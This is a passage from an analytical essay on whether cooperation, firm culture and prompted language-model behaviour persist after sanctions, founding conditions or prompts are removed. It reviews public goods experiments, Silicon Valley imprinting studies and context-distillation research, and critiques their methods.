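Powers and colleagues propose a different test, which removes the need for cooperation without manipulating the structure. When iron is scarce, some bacteria release molecules that collect it. These molecules take energy to make, but neighbouring cells benefit from them too. When iron is plentiful, this cooperation is no longer useful, and propagules might evolve to contain more cells. If the experimenter then made iron scarce again, propagules should become smaller. An immediate change would suggest a plastic response, while a change that took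 many generations would suggest an evolved one.

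## Human cooperation after sanctions are withdrawn

With people, an experimenter can fine or reward the members of a group for a while, stop, and record what they do next. There are three possible results:

- Cooperation lasts, because members have formed a habit or learned a norm, which is an idea of how one ought to behave.
- It returns to its earlier level, because members cooperated only to avoid the sanction, or because they no longer expect others to cooperate.
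- It falls below that level, because the sanction has damaged trust or replaced a motive that people had before. Economists and psychologists call this replacement *crowding out*.

### The public goods game

Most of these experiments use a *public goods game*. In a common version, each of four players receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a shared project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each player, whoever contributed it. A player who contributes *g* tokens therefore earns

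20 − g + 0.4 × (total contributions of all four players)

If everyone contributes everything, each player earns 0.4 × 80 = 32 tokens. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If three players contribute everything and the fourth nothing, the three earn 24 each and the free rider earns 44. A player loses 0.6 tokens for each token contributed, so someone who cares only about money contributes nothing, even though all four would do better if everyone contributed.

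In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999; journal version 2000) added a stage in which players see one another's contributions and can pay to punish. Each punishment point takes away 10 percent of the target's earnings for that round, and two points cost the punisher 2 tokens. If each of the three contributors in the example gives the free rider two points, the free rider ends up with 17.6 tokens and the contributors with 22 tokens each. Many players paid to punish, although a selfish player never would.

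### When the punishment stage ends

Fehr and Gächter's 112 students played ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Some stayed in the same group of four, while the computer regrouped others at random every round. Some played the punishment rounds first and others played them second, so players who had lost the option to punish can be compared with players who had not yet had it.

When punishment was available, eight of the ten fixed groups came close to full cooperation. Contributions dropped immediately after the experimenters removed punishment. Among the regrouped players, contributions fell from about 12 tokens to slightly below 2 within eight rounds.

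Lefebvre and Stenger (2020), in *Short- & long-term effects of monetary and non-monetary incentives to cooperate*, used the same payoffs with 200 people in fixed groups. One fifth of them played 30 rounds without incentives. The others played 15 rounds in which they could fine or reward one another, or express approval or disapproval, and then 15 rounds without these incentives. These participants knew from the start when the incentives would end.

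In two experiments reported in *Unintended Consequences of Cooperation Inducing and Maintaining Mechanisms in Public Goods Dilemmas* (Chen, Pillutla and Yao, 2009), the experimenters rather than the players imposed the fines and rewards. The table shows average contributions as a percentage of the most players could have given. For Lefebvre and Stenger, the table includes only the groups with fines.

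| Experiment | Under the sanction | After removal | Beginners without sanctions | Equally experienced players without sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fehr and Gächter, fixed groups | 81 | 37 | 38 | Not tested |
| Fehr and Gächter, regrouped players | 60 | 17 | 23 | Not tested |
| Lefebvre and Stenger, fines | 76 | 45 | 37 | 15 |
| Chen and colleagues, Hong Kong | 56 | 39 | Not reported | 53 |
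| Chen and colleagues, United States | 60 | 31 | 49 | 30 |

Lefebvre and Stenger concluded that the incentives had lasting effects, which seems to contradict the sudden drop in contributions that Fehr and Gächter found. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison. Without sanctions, contributions usually start at around half the maximum and decline as the game goes on. In both experiments, players contributed roughly as much as beginners just after the punishment stage was removed. Their cooperation appears to have persisted only when they are compared with players whose cooperation has already declined for 15 rounds.

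Lefebvre and Stenger acknowledge that participants may have treated the removal as a fresh start. Ruling this out would have required control groups that paused after 15 rounds and then began again. The fines may still have had a lasting effect, since contributions in the last five rounds averaged 7.4 tokens, against 5.1 for beginners at the same stage of their game. Lefebvre and Stenger say in their abstract that the effects of rewards persist more strongly than those of punishments, but contributions in those last rounds were only 4.7 tokens after monetary rewards and 5.0 after expressions of approval.

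### Why one selfish member can be enough

If all players are selfish, contributing nothing is the only stable outcome of the public goods game, so cooperation cannot sustain itself once the sanction ends.

Many people are not selfish in this sense, however. They are *conditional cooperators*, who contribute if others do. Lefebvre and Stenger use a model in which players dislike earning more than the rest of their group. Suppose that all four contribute the same amount and one of them then holds back a token. This player gains 0.6 tokens and the others lose 0.4 each, so the player moves one token ahead of everyone else. If being a token ahead feels as bad as losing β tokens, the net gain is

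0.6 − β

Any equal level of contributions is stable if all four players have a β of at least 0.6, but if even one player's β is lower, the only stable level is zero. If half of all people had a β of at least 0.6, only one in 16 randomly formed groups could keep cooperating without sanctions.

A few members who are willing to punish can make contributing worthwhile for selfish members. After punishment ends, the selfish members stop contributing. Conditional cooperators, who contribute when others do, then stop as they notice that others have.

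Cooperation should last more easily in tasks where each member benefits from cooperating as long as the others do. For example, when a team's pay depends on its least industrious member, nobody gains by slacking while everyone else works hard, or by working hard alone. High and low effort are both stable outcomes, so high effort can persist after incentives are reduced. Lefebvre and Stenger report that Brandts and Cooper (2006) found that reducing incentives in such a game had little effect on later effort. In a similar experiment, however, effort returned to its earlier level.

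### Do sanctions destroy trust?

When someone cooperates under threat of a fine, others can't easily tell whether that person would have cooperated anyway. They may therefore attribute the cooperation to the fine and expect little cooperation from one another once it is removed.

In *Undermining trust and cooperation*, Mulder and colleagues (2006) ran three experiments on cooperation after a sanction is withdrawn. Participants who had experienced a sanction trusted their fellow group members less than participants who had not. The sanction also reduced cooperation when trust had initially been high. Later experiments with this design consistently found lower trust, but many found no significant difference in cooperation.

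Chen and colleagues suspected that cooperation would suffer more after a sanction ended if players had seen others free ride despite it. In their Hong Kong experiment, 160 students played in groups of four and saw everyone's contributions after each round. In some groups, players were fined for contributing less than half their points, and in others the highest contributor received a bonus. After five rounds the experimenters removed the fines and bonuses, and contributions in those groups fell well below those in the control groups.

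The American experiment, with 128 students, did not reproduce this. Participants imagined working for a web-design company and divided their hours between a team project and their own work over three simulated weeks of five decisions each. Sanctions applied only in the second week. Trust was lower under the sanctions (2.98 on a seven-point scale) than in the control groups (3.34), but in the third week the sanctioned and control groups contributed almost identical amounts.

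Chen and colleagues count the decline from 4.45 hours in the first week to 3.07 in the third as evidence that sanctions undermine cooperation. This is unconvincing because the control groups declined more, from 4.89 to 3.03. In the Hong Kong experiment, the sanction applied from the first round, so we cannot use earlier behaviour to check whether the groups started out alike. There is fairly good evidence that trust suffers, but mixed evidence that cooperation falls below its normal level.

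Some of the American groups received a moral appeal from a fictional supervisor instead of a sanction. They contributed 5.01 hours in the third week. With eight groups per condition, the difference from the control groups was only marginally significant. As Chen and colleagues point out, an experimenter cannot really withdraw an appeal once people have heard it, so this comparison may favour appeals.

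What people are told when a sanction ends may also affect their trust in one another. In the preprint *Maintaining cooperation through vertical communication of trust when removing sanctions*, Posten, Uğurlar and colleagues (2025) report that giving players an explicit message of trust when sanctions were removed increased their trust in one another in all four studies, including one with peer punishment. If a message can counteract the loss of trust, that loss probably depends more on how people interpret the sanction than on a lasting change in character.

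Sanctions can also make people want to keep them. *The effect of feedback on support for a sanctioning system* (Mulder, van Dijk and colleagues, 2005) found that having a sanctioning system made people more pessimistic about achieving the best result for the group. People strongly supported an existing system whatever feedback they received. Like manufacturers with their standard parts, the group had come to depend on the system instead of outgrowing it.

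### Habits formed under good institutions

Institutions may change how people prefer to behave, as well as their beliefs about others, such as distrust. Peysakhovich and Rand (2016) studied this change in preferences in *Habits of Virtue* without using a sanction. Their 96 participants played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which the prospect of meeting the same partner again gave them an incentive to cooperate.

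In one version, each game had a 7 in 8 chance of continuing after every round. A player who defected against a cooperative partner gained 1 unit immediately but, if the partner stopped cooperating in response, lost 3 units in every later round, or 21 on average. In the other version, the chance was 1 in 8, and a player who defected gained 2 units immediately and lost only about 0.4 later on average. As intended, most players learned to cooperate in the long games and to defect in the short ones.

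Everyone then played several games once each, with anonymous partners and nothing to gain from cooperating. In the *dictator game*, one player alone decides how to divide a sum of money with another. Players from the long games gave away 22.7 percent, and those from the short games gave away 9.5 percent. Beliefs about what the recipient would do cannot explain this gap, since the recipient does nothing. Gratitude towards earlier partners does not seem to explain it either, because the gap also appeared in a repetition with 237 Americans online, where the recipients had not taken part in the first stage. Players there gave away 27.4 percent after long games and 16.5 percent after short ones.

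Peysakhovich and Rand attribute the gap to habit. As evidence, they report that the gap was clear among the 65 participants who made at least one mistake on three puzzles with tempting wrong answers. They found no significant gap among the 31 who solved all three and were presumably better at overriding a first impulse.

In *From good institutions to good norms*, Stagnaro, Arechar and Rand (2017) studied sanctions imposed by a central authority. They put 516 Americans into groups of three for ten rounds of a public goods game. In some groups, each player had a 5 to 20 percent chance of being inspected each round, and anyone inspected was fined 1.5 points for each point held back. Even at 20 percent, the expected fine was 0.3 points per point held back, less than the 0.5 or 0.6 points a player lost on balance by contributing one. But players contributed 83 percent of their points with inspections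 and 46 percent without, and a 5 percent chance worked about as well as a 20 percent chance. Perhaps the inspections mainly reassured conditional cooperators that others would contribute too.

Afterwards, players from the groups with inspections gave a stranger 32.4 percent in a dictator game, while players from the other groups gave 25.3 percent. This shows that a formal sanction does not always crowd out generosity. However, neither this experiment nor the one by Peysakhovich and Rand had a neutral comparison group, so the good institutions may have made people more generous or the bad ones may have made them less so.

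The effect may also be brief. The gap between the two groups was nearly 12 percentage points when the dictator game came directly after the public goods game, but less than 3 when another game came in between. The difference between the two orders was not statistically significant, but it is consistent with an effect that fades quickly or is disrupted by a new task.

### What people learn while fines are in force

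Galbiati, Henry and Jacquemet (2018), in *Dynamic effects of enforcement on cooperation*, studied how fines in a game with one partner affected behaviour with the next. The 46 participants each played about 20 repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas, with a new partner every time. At the start of each game, the computer randomly set whether defecting would carry a fine.

In the later games, a fine in the previous game made people somewhat more cooperative. In games without a fine, 17 percent of players cooperated in the first round if their previous game had one, compared with 14 percent if it did not. In games with a fine, the figures were 52 and 41 percent.

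Nearly all of the fine's effect on later cooperation came from how a player's previous partner had behaved. Players whose last partner had cooperated were about 13 percentage points more likely to cooperate. Once Galbiati and colleagues controlled for the partner's behavior, a player's own experience of the fine no longer made a detectable difference.

A fine can therefore affect people who never faced it. It leads one player to cooperate with a second, who is then more likely to cooperate with a third. But the influence weakens with time. A partner's cooperation raised a player's chance of cooperating by about 13 percentage points one game later, 11 points two games later and 4 points three games later.

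In the first seven games, past fines instead reduced cooperation. Galbiati, Henry and Jacquemet (2019), in *Learning to cooperate in the shadow of the law*, report that when the current game had a fine, 38 percent of players cooperated if their previous game also had one, compared with 54 percent if it did not. Their explanation is that new players are still finding out how cooperative others are, and they learn little from cooperation under threat of a fine. In the published version (2025), they estimate that when there is no fine, seeing a partner cooperate rather than defect raises later cooperation by 10 percent. With a fine, the increase is half as large.

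This could explain some of the conflicting results on removal. Early on, a sanction may prevent members from learning that they could rely on one another without it. Once they know one another's habits, a sanction interferes less with learning, and the cooperation it produces can spread. The study had only 46 participants, though, so the change from a negative to a positive effect needs confirmation in a larger sample.

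Enforcement can also increase cooperation in activities it does not cover. Engl, Riedl and Weber (2021), in *Spillover Effects of Institutions on Cooperative Behavior, Preferences, and Beliefs*, had groups play two identical public goods games, with enforcement in only one. Contributions generally rose in the other game too, by up to 30 to 40 percent of the direct effect according to a 2017 version of the paper. People became more willing to match others' contributions, and their beliefs about others improved. Because enforcement continued in one game, the experiment does not show what would remain if enforcement were removed completely.

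Engl and colleagues also compared rules chosen by groups with rules imposed by the experimenters. The spillover grew over time only when groups chose their own rules. Further tests indicated that this growth depended less on the choice itself than on how the rules in force changed over time, so these results don't establish that people internalize a rule because they voted for it.

### Outside the laboratory

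In the best-known field case, described by Gneezy and Rustichini in 2000, Israeli day-care centres fined parents who collected their children late. Lateness increased, and it stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Stagnaro and colleagues present the increase as crowding out, in which parents came to see lateness as a service they were paying for instead of an imposition on the staff. Parents may also have learned that nothing worse than a modest fine would happen to them. Either way, removing the fine did not restore the old behaviour, which is hysteresis. But the fine had never produced punctuality, so this is an example of a sanction doing lasting harm, not of a cooperative trait persisting after a sanction is removed.

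Governments and other organizations offer conservation payments to people to protect the forests or other land they use, usually for a limited period. Lefebvre and Stenger report that in many such programmes the effect did not last beyond the end of the agreement. But they also cite cases in the United States and Brazil where households kept using less electricity after energy-saving programmes ended, although the effect shrank.

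The difference may be that some changes require continued sacrifice. A household that has bought an efficient refrigerator saves electricity without further effort, whatever its neighbours do. Someone who stops cutting trees gives up income every year and may see others cut them instead.

### A short carry-over or a norm

These experiments provide little evidence about how long a sanction must last for cooperation to continue without it. Lefebvre and Stenger varied the length of the reward period from 10 to 20 rounds, and contributions afterwards stayed above those of the control groups in each case. But the variants with 10 and 20 rounds had only five groups each, and each session took little more than an hour. When players did not know how many rounds remained after the rewards ended, the difference from the control groups was not significant.

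Keeping the same people together does not clearly make cooperation last longer once sanctions end. In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, fixed groups contributed about twice as much as regrouped players after punishment was removed. But fixed groups also contributed far more among players who had never had punishment, so staying together seems to help cooperation in general.

A norm can maintain itself only if members respond to those who break it. Most removal experiments cannot detect such responses. Fehr and Gächter's players punished one another at their own expense, and the experimenters supplied only the means. When the experimenters removed the punishment stage, they also removed the group's own method of enforcement. Contributions then fell, but this does not show that the players had no norm, because even those who still objected to free riding could respond only by contributing less.

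In Peysakhovich and Rand's second experiment, with 122 participants, those who had played long games were more willing to pay to punish selfish behaviour towards someone else. Stagnaro and colleagues found no such direct effect after central inspections, even though the inspections had made people more generous. This may be because players in long games have to respond to defectors themselves, whereas an inspector does it for them. If so, sanctions by group members would be more likely to leave a norm behind than sanctions by an authority. However, the two experiments differ in many other ways, and both measured punishment within the same session.

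A better test would remove a centrally imposed fine but still let members criticize, punish or exclude one another. Control groups would have the same options throughout but never the fine. The experimenter would gradually replace the members with newcomers and follow the groups for weeks or months. If contributions stayed high only among the original members, this would suggest a personal habit. If newcomers learned to contribute and then corrected later arrivals, the group itself would be maintaining the norm.

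## Organizational imprinting in firms

Firms can last for decades while their members change, so studying them can show whether a collective trait outlasts both its original conditions and the people who first had it. Organizational theorists call the lasting influence of a firm's early conditions *imprinting*. The word comes from research on animal behaviour, where it describes how a newly hatched gosling follows the first large moving thing it sees and keeps following it.

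Marquis (2019), in *Theorizing Historical Processes*, repeats the definition that he and András Tilcsik proposed in 2013. It has three elements:

- The organization goes through a sensitive period, such as its founding, when its surroundings influence it unusually strongly.
- During this period it takes on traits that reflect prominent features of its environment.
- The traits persist even though the environment later changes significantly.

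The external support for a firm's traits is the environment in which it was founded, and that support is removed when the environment later changes. A researcher who calls a trait an imprint is therefore already claiming that it persisted after the support was removed.

The idea of imprinting goes back to a 1965 essay by the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe, a version of which appeared online as *Social structure and the founding of organizations* (2010). Stinchcombe argued that founders can use only the ways of organizing that their own time offers. Organizations of a given type tend to appear when a suitable form becomes available, and they often keep that form long afterwards. In the mid-twentieth century, for example, trades older than the factory, such as farming and shopkeeping, still relied more on unpaid family labour than newer industries did. Stinchcombe argued that an old form may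 persist because it still works well and because people may come to regard it as the proper one, though only the second reason is clearly a case of imprinting.

### How a firm keeps a founding trait

A founder has to start from some idea of how to run a firm, which Burton describes as a mental model that belongs to a particular culture and period. Hiring then spreads the founder's model. A founder who wants the firm to feel like a family hires people who will fit in, and the firm's reputation attracts more of them.

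Routines and formal rules can preserve the model after these people leave. They also support one another. For instance, training staff is more worthwhile if few of them quit, so a firm that trains heavily has more reason to keep its retention policies. This is generative entrenchment, because changing one practice makes others less useful.

Investors can help preserve a founding model, because they may distrust a firm that changes its model for no obvious reason. But they can also push a firm to abandon it. Rigoglioso (2007), summarizing research at Stanford, reports that some Silicon Valley founders and chief executives switched to tighter control under pressure from investors, particularly when money was short.

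### Young firms in Silicon Valley

The Stanford researchers began in 1994 with technology firms that were at most about ten years old and had at least ten employees. *The Road Taken* (Baron, Burton and Hannan, 1996) describes the first 100 firms, whose median age was just under six years. Interviewers asked a founder of each firm what organizational model, or "blueprint", they had started with, and asked the current chief executive what model they had now. The researchers classified the answers by what was supposed to bind employees to the firm, how the firm chose them and how it controlled their work.

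Hannan, Baron and colleagues (2006), in *Organizational identities and the hazard of change*, compare the two answers for 156 firms:

| Blueprint | Employees stay for | Firm selects for | Control through | Firms founded on it | Same type later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Interesting work | Skills | Peers and culture | 49 | 25 |
| Star | Interesting work | Potential | Professional standards | 13 | 6 |
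| Commitment | Emotional ties | Cultural fit | Peers and culture | 11 | 7 |
| Bureaucracy | Interesting work | Skills | Formal rules | 8 | 5 |
| Autocracy | Money | Skills | Direct supervision | 5 | 3 |
| None of these | Various | Various | Various | 70 | 48 |

By this count, 94 firms (60 percent) still had the same type of blueprint. Hannan and colleagues count 75 firms as changed, apparently because they include 13 unclassified firms that had moved from one mixture to another. By their count, about half the firms changed their blueprint within a few years, which is not strong persistence.

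The founder's blueprint changed in 42 of the 60 firms that had appointed an outsider as chief executive, but in only 33 of the other 96. In many firms, the blueprint may therefore have depended on the founder or other insiders staying in charge.

Other effects of the founding lasted longer. *Labor Pains* (Baron, Hannan and Burton, 2001) reports that the founder's blueprint predicted how much management and administration a firm had at the time of the study, but the current chief executive's blueprint did not. A founder's ideas can therefore continue to shape a firm's structure after its leaders have adopted different ones. The result also makes it less likely that founders had adjusted their memories to fit the present.

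In the first 100 firms, the founder's model also predicted which personnel practices the firm adopted and how soon. Firms with a commitment, star or engineering model hired their first full-time personnel manager at a rate at least eight times that of firms whose founders saw work mainly as an exchange of labour for money. However, the difference was no longer statistically significant once Baron and colleagues controlled for the founder's business strategy. Founders tended to choose the model and the strategy together, so it is hard to tell which had the lasting effect.

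### What it cost to change

In *Labor Pains*, Baron and colleagues used staff turnover figures from about 100 of the firms. Their simplest analysis implies that about 7 percent of employees left each year if the blueprint had not changed, and about 21 percent if it had changed in all three respects. They report a difference of only 4 percentage points because they squared the difference between two square roots. Squaring each root before subtracting gives about 14 points. The extra departures seemed to be concentrated among the longest-serving employees, which suggests that people left because the firm was no longer like the one they had joined.

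Hannan and colleagues followed the firms until June 2001. Of the 154 firms in this analysis, 28 failed. Changing the blueprint roughly tripled the failure rate, while appointing an outsider as chief executive without changing the blueprint had no detectable effect.

Among the 42 firms that went public during the study, changing the blueprint reduced growth in market value by about 5 percent a month if no outsider had taken over. Hannan and colleagues calculate that after three years, a firm with a stable blueprint would be worth 5.8 times as much as an otherwise identical firm that changed its blueprint. They assume that each month's loss is permanent, but in their equation about 2 percent of the gap, measured in logarithms, closes every month, which reduces the ratio to about 3.6.

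Changing the blueprint may not have caused all of this damage. The researchers didn't know when each firm had changed, so high turnover could have come before the change. They recorded failures only after the interviews, so the failures themselves can't have caused the changes, but a firm already in trouble might change its blueprint and later fail. Rigoglioso describes such a case, in which investors demanded tighter control during a cash shortage. Hannan and colleagues controlled for revenue, but they had no revenue figures for about a third of the monthly records and entered the missing figures as zero.

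### Other reasons why old traits persist

A survey may find that old firms still have the traits of their founding era even if imprinting had nothing to do with it. Three other explanations predict much the same pattern, and each requires different data to check:

| Explanation | What else should be true | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Imprinting | Old firms keep the trait, but similar firms founded after the change do not adopt it | Old and new firms in the same market |
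| Selective survival | Many firms dropped the trait, and most of those have closed | Full histories, including closed firms |
| The trait still pays | New firms adopt it too, and do well with it | Choices and results of new firms |
| The old environment partly remains | The trait is strongest where the old conditions survive | Places or periods that differ in how much has changed |

Selective survival can make founding models look much more persistent than they are. Suppose half of a group of firms drop their founding model early on, and 9 percent of these firms close each year, compared with 3 percent of the firms that keep it. This is the threefold difference found in Silicon Valley. About 78 percent of the surviving firms would have their original model after 20 years, and about 93 percent after 40 years. A researcher who studied only the survivors would conclude that firms rarely change.

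The Stanford researchers reduced survivorship bias by choosing young firms and following them until some failed. Some bias remained because a firm had to survive long enough to reach ten employees before it could enter the sample. Baron and colleagues found no noticeable differences between the youngest firms and the rest, which suggests that the bias was small.

It is harder to rule out that firms kept the commitment model because it was useful. None of the firms founded on it failed during the study, and they went public at about three times the rate of firms founded on the engineering model. Only 11 firms were founded on the commitment model, but their success gave their founders little reason to change it.

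Dropping a trait can harm a firm whose employees and routines depend on it, even if a new firm would do better without it. Comparing firms that keep a trait with firms that drop it therefore does not establish whether the trait suits present conditions. New firms have no such history, so their choices are clearer evidence. These firms serve the same purpose as the control populations in Bourrat's simulations, which lived without the scaffold from the start.

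The Silicon Valley study is also a weak test of the third element in the definition of imprinting, that traits persist after the environment changes. When the researchers compared the two blueprints, most of the firms were only a few years old and were still hiring engineers in the same region. The technology bust of 2000 changed their environment more sharply, and the main results held in both boom and bust. But the researchers did not interview the firms again to see which blueprints had survived.

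### Firms after socialism

The end of central planning was a much larger change. Kriauciunas and Kale reported in 2006 that Lithuanian firms with a stronger socialist imprint had more difficulty changing their operating knowledge (how to produce and sell) after the country moved to a market economy. Lithuania had also left the Soviet Union, so less of the old political order remained to support the old habits. Selective survival could still explain what researchers find in such firms, but here it would tend to remove the firms that had adapted least, in which case the surviving firms would understate the original imprint.

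China is a less clear case because the founding environment has only partly changed. Marquis cites research which found that a socialist imprint leads many Chinese firms to give more of their profits to society. But the Communist Party still governs China, and a firm may still gain officials' goodwill by being generous.

Marquis and Qiao studied Chinese entrepreneurs whose Communist education had taught them to distrust foreign capitalism. These entrepreneurs were less inclined to expand abroad, even after the government came to favour foreign trade. The effect was weaker among those whose contacts later gave them more favourable information about foreign capitalism. This suggests that new experience can correct such distrust. Party members may also have had better connections at home, and so less reason to expand abroad. Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing entrepreneurs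 with equally good connections who joined the Party before and after its attitude to foreign business changed.

In this research the entrepreneur carries the imprint, and the firm may have been founded after the old order ended. If the firm's strategy changed as soon as the entrepreneur sold it, the trait would not have become internal to the firm.

### How imprints fade

Firms can gradually lose their founding model as they grow. Of the 49 Silicon Valley firms founded on the engineering model, 12 had a chief executive with a bureaucratic blueprint by the time Baron and colleagues first visited. Among the first 100 firms, those that were larger were faster to adopt 18 of the 25 personnel practices examined, including staff handbooks, training and formal evaluation. Age made a significant difference for only seven of the practices. A firm that stays small may therefore stay informal simply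 because it has not yet needed rules.

Some blueprints may also be less durable than others, but the evidence is inconsistent. An analysis of the first 100 firms found the star and commitment models less stable than the engineering model, but in the larger sample, commitment was among the most stable. With so few firms of each type, a handful of cases can reverse the ranking.

### Persistence without heredity

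An imprint meets part of the definition of endogenization if the firm's own hiring and training maintain the trait after the founding environment is gone, because the trait is then internal to the firm. A firm can keep a trait by teaching it to each new employee, rather than by passing on genes as bacteria do.

To show that a firm's traits outlast its original members, researchers have to follow the firm until those members have left. Baron and colleagues calculate that at the average turnover of 13 percent a year, 43 percent of an original group of employees would remain after six years. After 20 years, about 6 percent would remain. Most of the Silicon Valley firms were too young for this test, so their traits may have lasted because the same people were still there. As with norms after a sanction ends, the best evidence comes from members who arrived later.

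A firm's trait can pass this test without being heritable in Lewontin's sense, which requires offspring to resemble their parents. A firm that keeps its routines for a century is a single collective, and its persistence does not show that new firms inherit those routines. The trait could still disappear from the industry if new firms organized themselves differently and drove the old ones out of business.

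When employees leave to start their own firms, the new firms are something like offspring of the old ones. Ahn and Greve (2025) used employees' online reviews to compare the cultures of start-ups with those of the firms where their founders had worked. Founders carried over more of the old firm's culture if they had worked there longer, and if that culture was coherent and distinctive. But people who stay at a firm for a long time may have suited its culture from the beginning, and might have created something similar even without working there.

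This kind of inheritance is also much looser than cell division. Founders can choose what they copy, combine practices from several employers, or imitate a firm where they never worked. The parent firm usually continues to exist, and its success need not produce more spin-offs, since unhappy employees may be the most likely to leave. A founding trait can therefore spread widely without making the firms that carry it better at producing spin-offs.

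## Context distillation: moving prompted behavior into model weights

A firm can turn its founder's instructions into routines that still work after the founder has left. Developers can do something similar with a *language model*, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. The probability of each token depends on the model's weights and its prompt. The *weights* are the numbers, often billions, that training adjusts, and they normally stay the same between conversations. The *prompt* is the text the model receives before it answers. It often includes standing instructions from the developer, called the *system prompt*.

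A prompt is an external support that a developer can remove in seconds. A model told to admit uncertainty may stop doing so once the prompt is removed. In *context distillation*, developers train a model to behave without a prompt as it did with the prompt, so that the behaviour depends only on the weights.

### Teacher and student

Distillation uses two copies of a model, or a larger model and a smaller one:

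1. The teacher receives the prompt and a question, and computes a probability for each possible next token.
2. The student receives only the question and does the same.
3. Training adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.
4. The process repeats over many tokens and many questions.

The usual measure of how far apart the two sets of probabilities are is the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*. In the form given in *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens* (2023), training reduces the loss

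loss = average over questions x of KL( p(y | t, x) ‖ q(y | x) )

where *t* is the prompt, *y* the answer, *p* the teacher's probabilities and *q* the student's. For a single token, the divergence is the sum of *p* ln(*p*/*q*) over all possible tokens.

Suppose that only two tokens are possible, "Perhaps" and "Yes". The teacher, whose prompt asks it to admit uncertainty, gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The student starts at 0.3 and 0.7, so the loss is

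0.8 ln(0.8/0.3) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.7) ≈ 0.53

When training has raised the student's probability of "Perhaps" to 0.6, the loss is about 0.09. At 0.8 the loss is zero, and the student answers this question as the teacher does without having received the prompt.

Askell, Bai and colleagues introduced the method in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) because a long prompt takes up space and computation every time the model runs. According to *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation* (2024), their prompt consisted of fourteen conversations with a model assistant. Training directly on those conversations would have made the model more likely to produce similar text, whereas distillation teaches it to respond as if they were in its prompt. In *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022), Snell, Klein and Zhong generalized the method to detailed instructions,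 worked examples and step-by-step reasoning.

### Training on the student's own answers

In the older method, the student trains on text it did not write, but when people use it, it has to continue its own text, including its mistakes. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, therefore let the student write each answer without the prompt. The teacher, which has the prompt, then computes its own probabilities at every point in that answer. Training on a model's own output in this way is called *on-policy*.

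Ye and colleagues also reverse the divergence, from KL(teacher ‖ student) to KL(student ‖ teacher), which changes which errors cost most:

| Teacher's probability of "Perhaps" | Student's probability of "Perhaps" | Loss, older order | Loss, reversed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.61 | 0.64 |

The reversed order penalizes the student more for often giving answers that the teacher almost never gives, while the older order penalizes it more for rarely giving answers that the teacher often gives.

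For two puzzle games, the prompt was a list of tips that a model had drawn from its own earlier attempts. For medical questions and for recognizing harmful posts, it was a set of written instructions. These are the percentages of correct answers or solved games:

| Task | Original model, no prompt | Original model with prompt | Older distillation, no prompt | On-policy distillation, no prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
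| Sokoban | 9.4 | 48.4 | 51.6 | 53.9 |
| Frozen Lake | 6.3 | 31.4 | 35.2 | 38.3 |
| Medical questions (Llama, 3 billion weights) | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
| Harmful posts (Llama, 3 billion weights) | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 |

The students did better without the prompt than the original models did with it. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the extra problems the students met during training. For the games, they also saved a copy of the student every two training steps and reported the one with the best test score, which inflates the student's results. In Sokoban, the student's lead over the prompted model is only 7 games out of 128, but the rise from 9 to 54 percent is much too large to be explained by picking the best copy.

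The medical and harmful-post tasks are small examples of training on a written specification, in which a developer describes the desired behaviour and trains the model until it no longer needs the description in its prompt. Answers to both tasks are easy to check. A specification of how to weigh conflicting instructions would be harder to distil, or at least the result would be harder to check.

It mattered that the teacher stayed fixed. When the teacher changed along with the student, Sokoban accuracy reached only 18.8 percent.

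### Putting the prompt back

If a behaviour has become fully internal, restoring the prompt should make no difference. Wang, Chen and colleagues tested this in *When Context Returns* (2026), using 14 combinations of task and model. In eight of them, restoring the prompt made the distilled student less accurate, and the student often got questions wrong that it had answered correctly without the prompt. In some of the others, the prompt still helped, which suggests that the student had absorbed only part of it.

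Wang and colleagues attribute the harm to the training loss, which constrains the student's behaviour only when the prompt is absent. They added a penalty for any difference between the student's answers with and without the prompt. This reduced the harm in 12 of the 14 combinations, and by an average of 7.2 percentage points across all 14.

Removing a scaffold is therefore only half of the test. A student model can keep the behavior without the prompt and still depend on the prompt being absent, much as the *Pseudomonas* lines had adapted to one transfer schedule.

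### Distilling a team into one model

An *agent* is a language model that works on a task over several steps, often with tools or other agents. A team of agents can outperform a single agent because one may detect another's mistake, but a team costs more to run. Developers have therefore used teams as teachers to train single models.

In *AgentArk* (Luo, Jin and colleagues, 2026), five agents, all copies of the same model, debated each problem. In each round, every agent read the others' reasoning and revised its own. The researchers kept reasoning that led to the correct answer, preferring cases where an agent had started wrong and corrected itself after criticism. They then trained a single smaller model in three ways: on the reasoning itself, on several different solutions to each problem, and with a separate model that scored each step.

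On average, the trained model did 4.8 percent better than an untrained single agent and only slightly worse than the debating team. The gains averaged 4 to 6 percent on the kind of problem used in training and 1 to 3 percent on other kinds. Scoring each step gave the most reliable improvement. Another language model, grading the answers, rated these students much higher than the untrained agent for checking intermediate steps (4.07 against 2.41) and somewhat higher for finding errors (2.78 against 1.97).

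It is less clear how much of this came from the debate. The debating agents had up to 32 billion weights and the students 8 billion or fewer, so a student might have gained from the reasoning of one large agent working alone. The main comparisons do not include a student trained that way. Using 10 or 20 debaters instead of 5 helped an 8-billion-weight student modestly and did not help one with 0.6 billion. With AgentVerse, a different form of collaboration, the best student's score on school mathematics rose only from 88.17 to 88.53 percent.

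Luo and colleagues deliberately discard the agents' roles and the structure of their exchanges. They cite research in which disrupting a team's structure hardly reduced its performance, and conclude that the team's value lies in the reasoning it produces. That may be right for mathematics problems, where one agent can in principle do all the work. They leave tool use and memory to future research, but members are more likely to hold different information or do different jobs in tasks that involve these.

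In *Chain-of-Agents*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) keep more of the structure. They trained a model first on recorded runs of multi-agent systems and then with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful results. The resulting model imitates a team by switching between roles and tools as it works. It set records on web and coding tasks.

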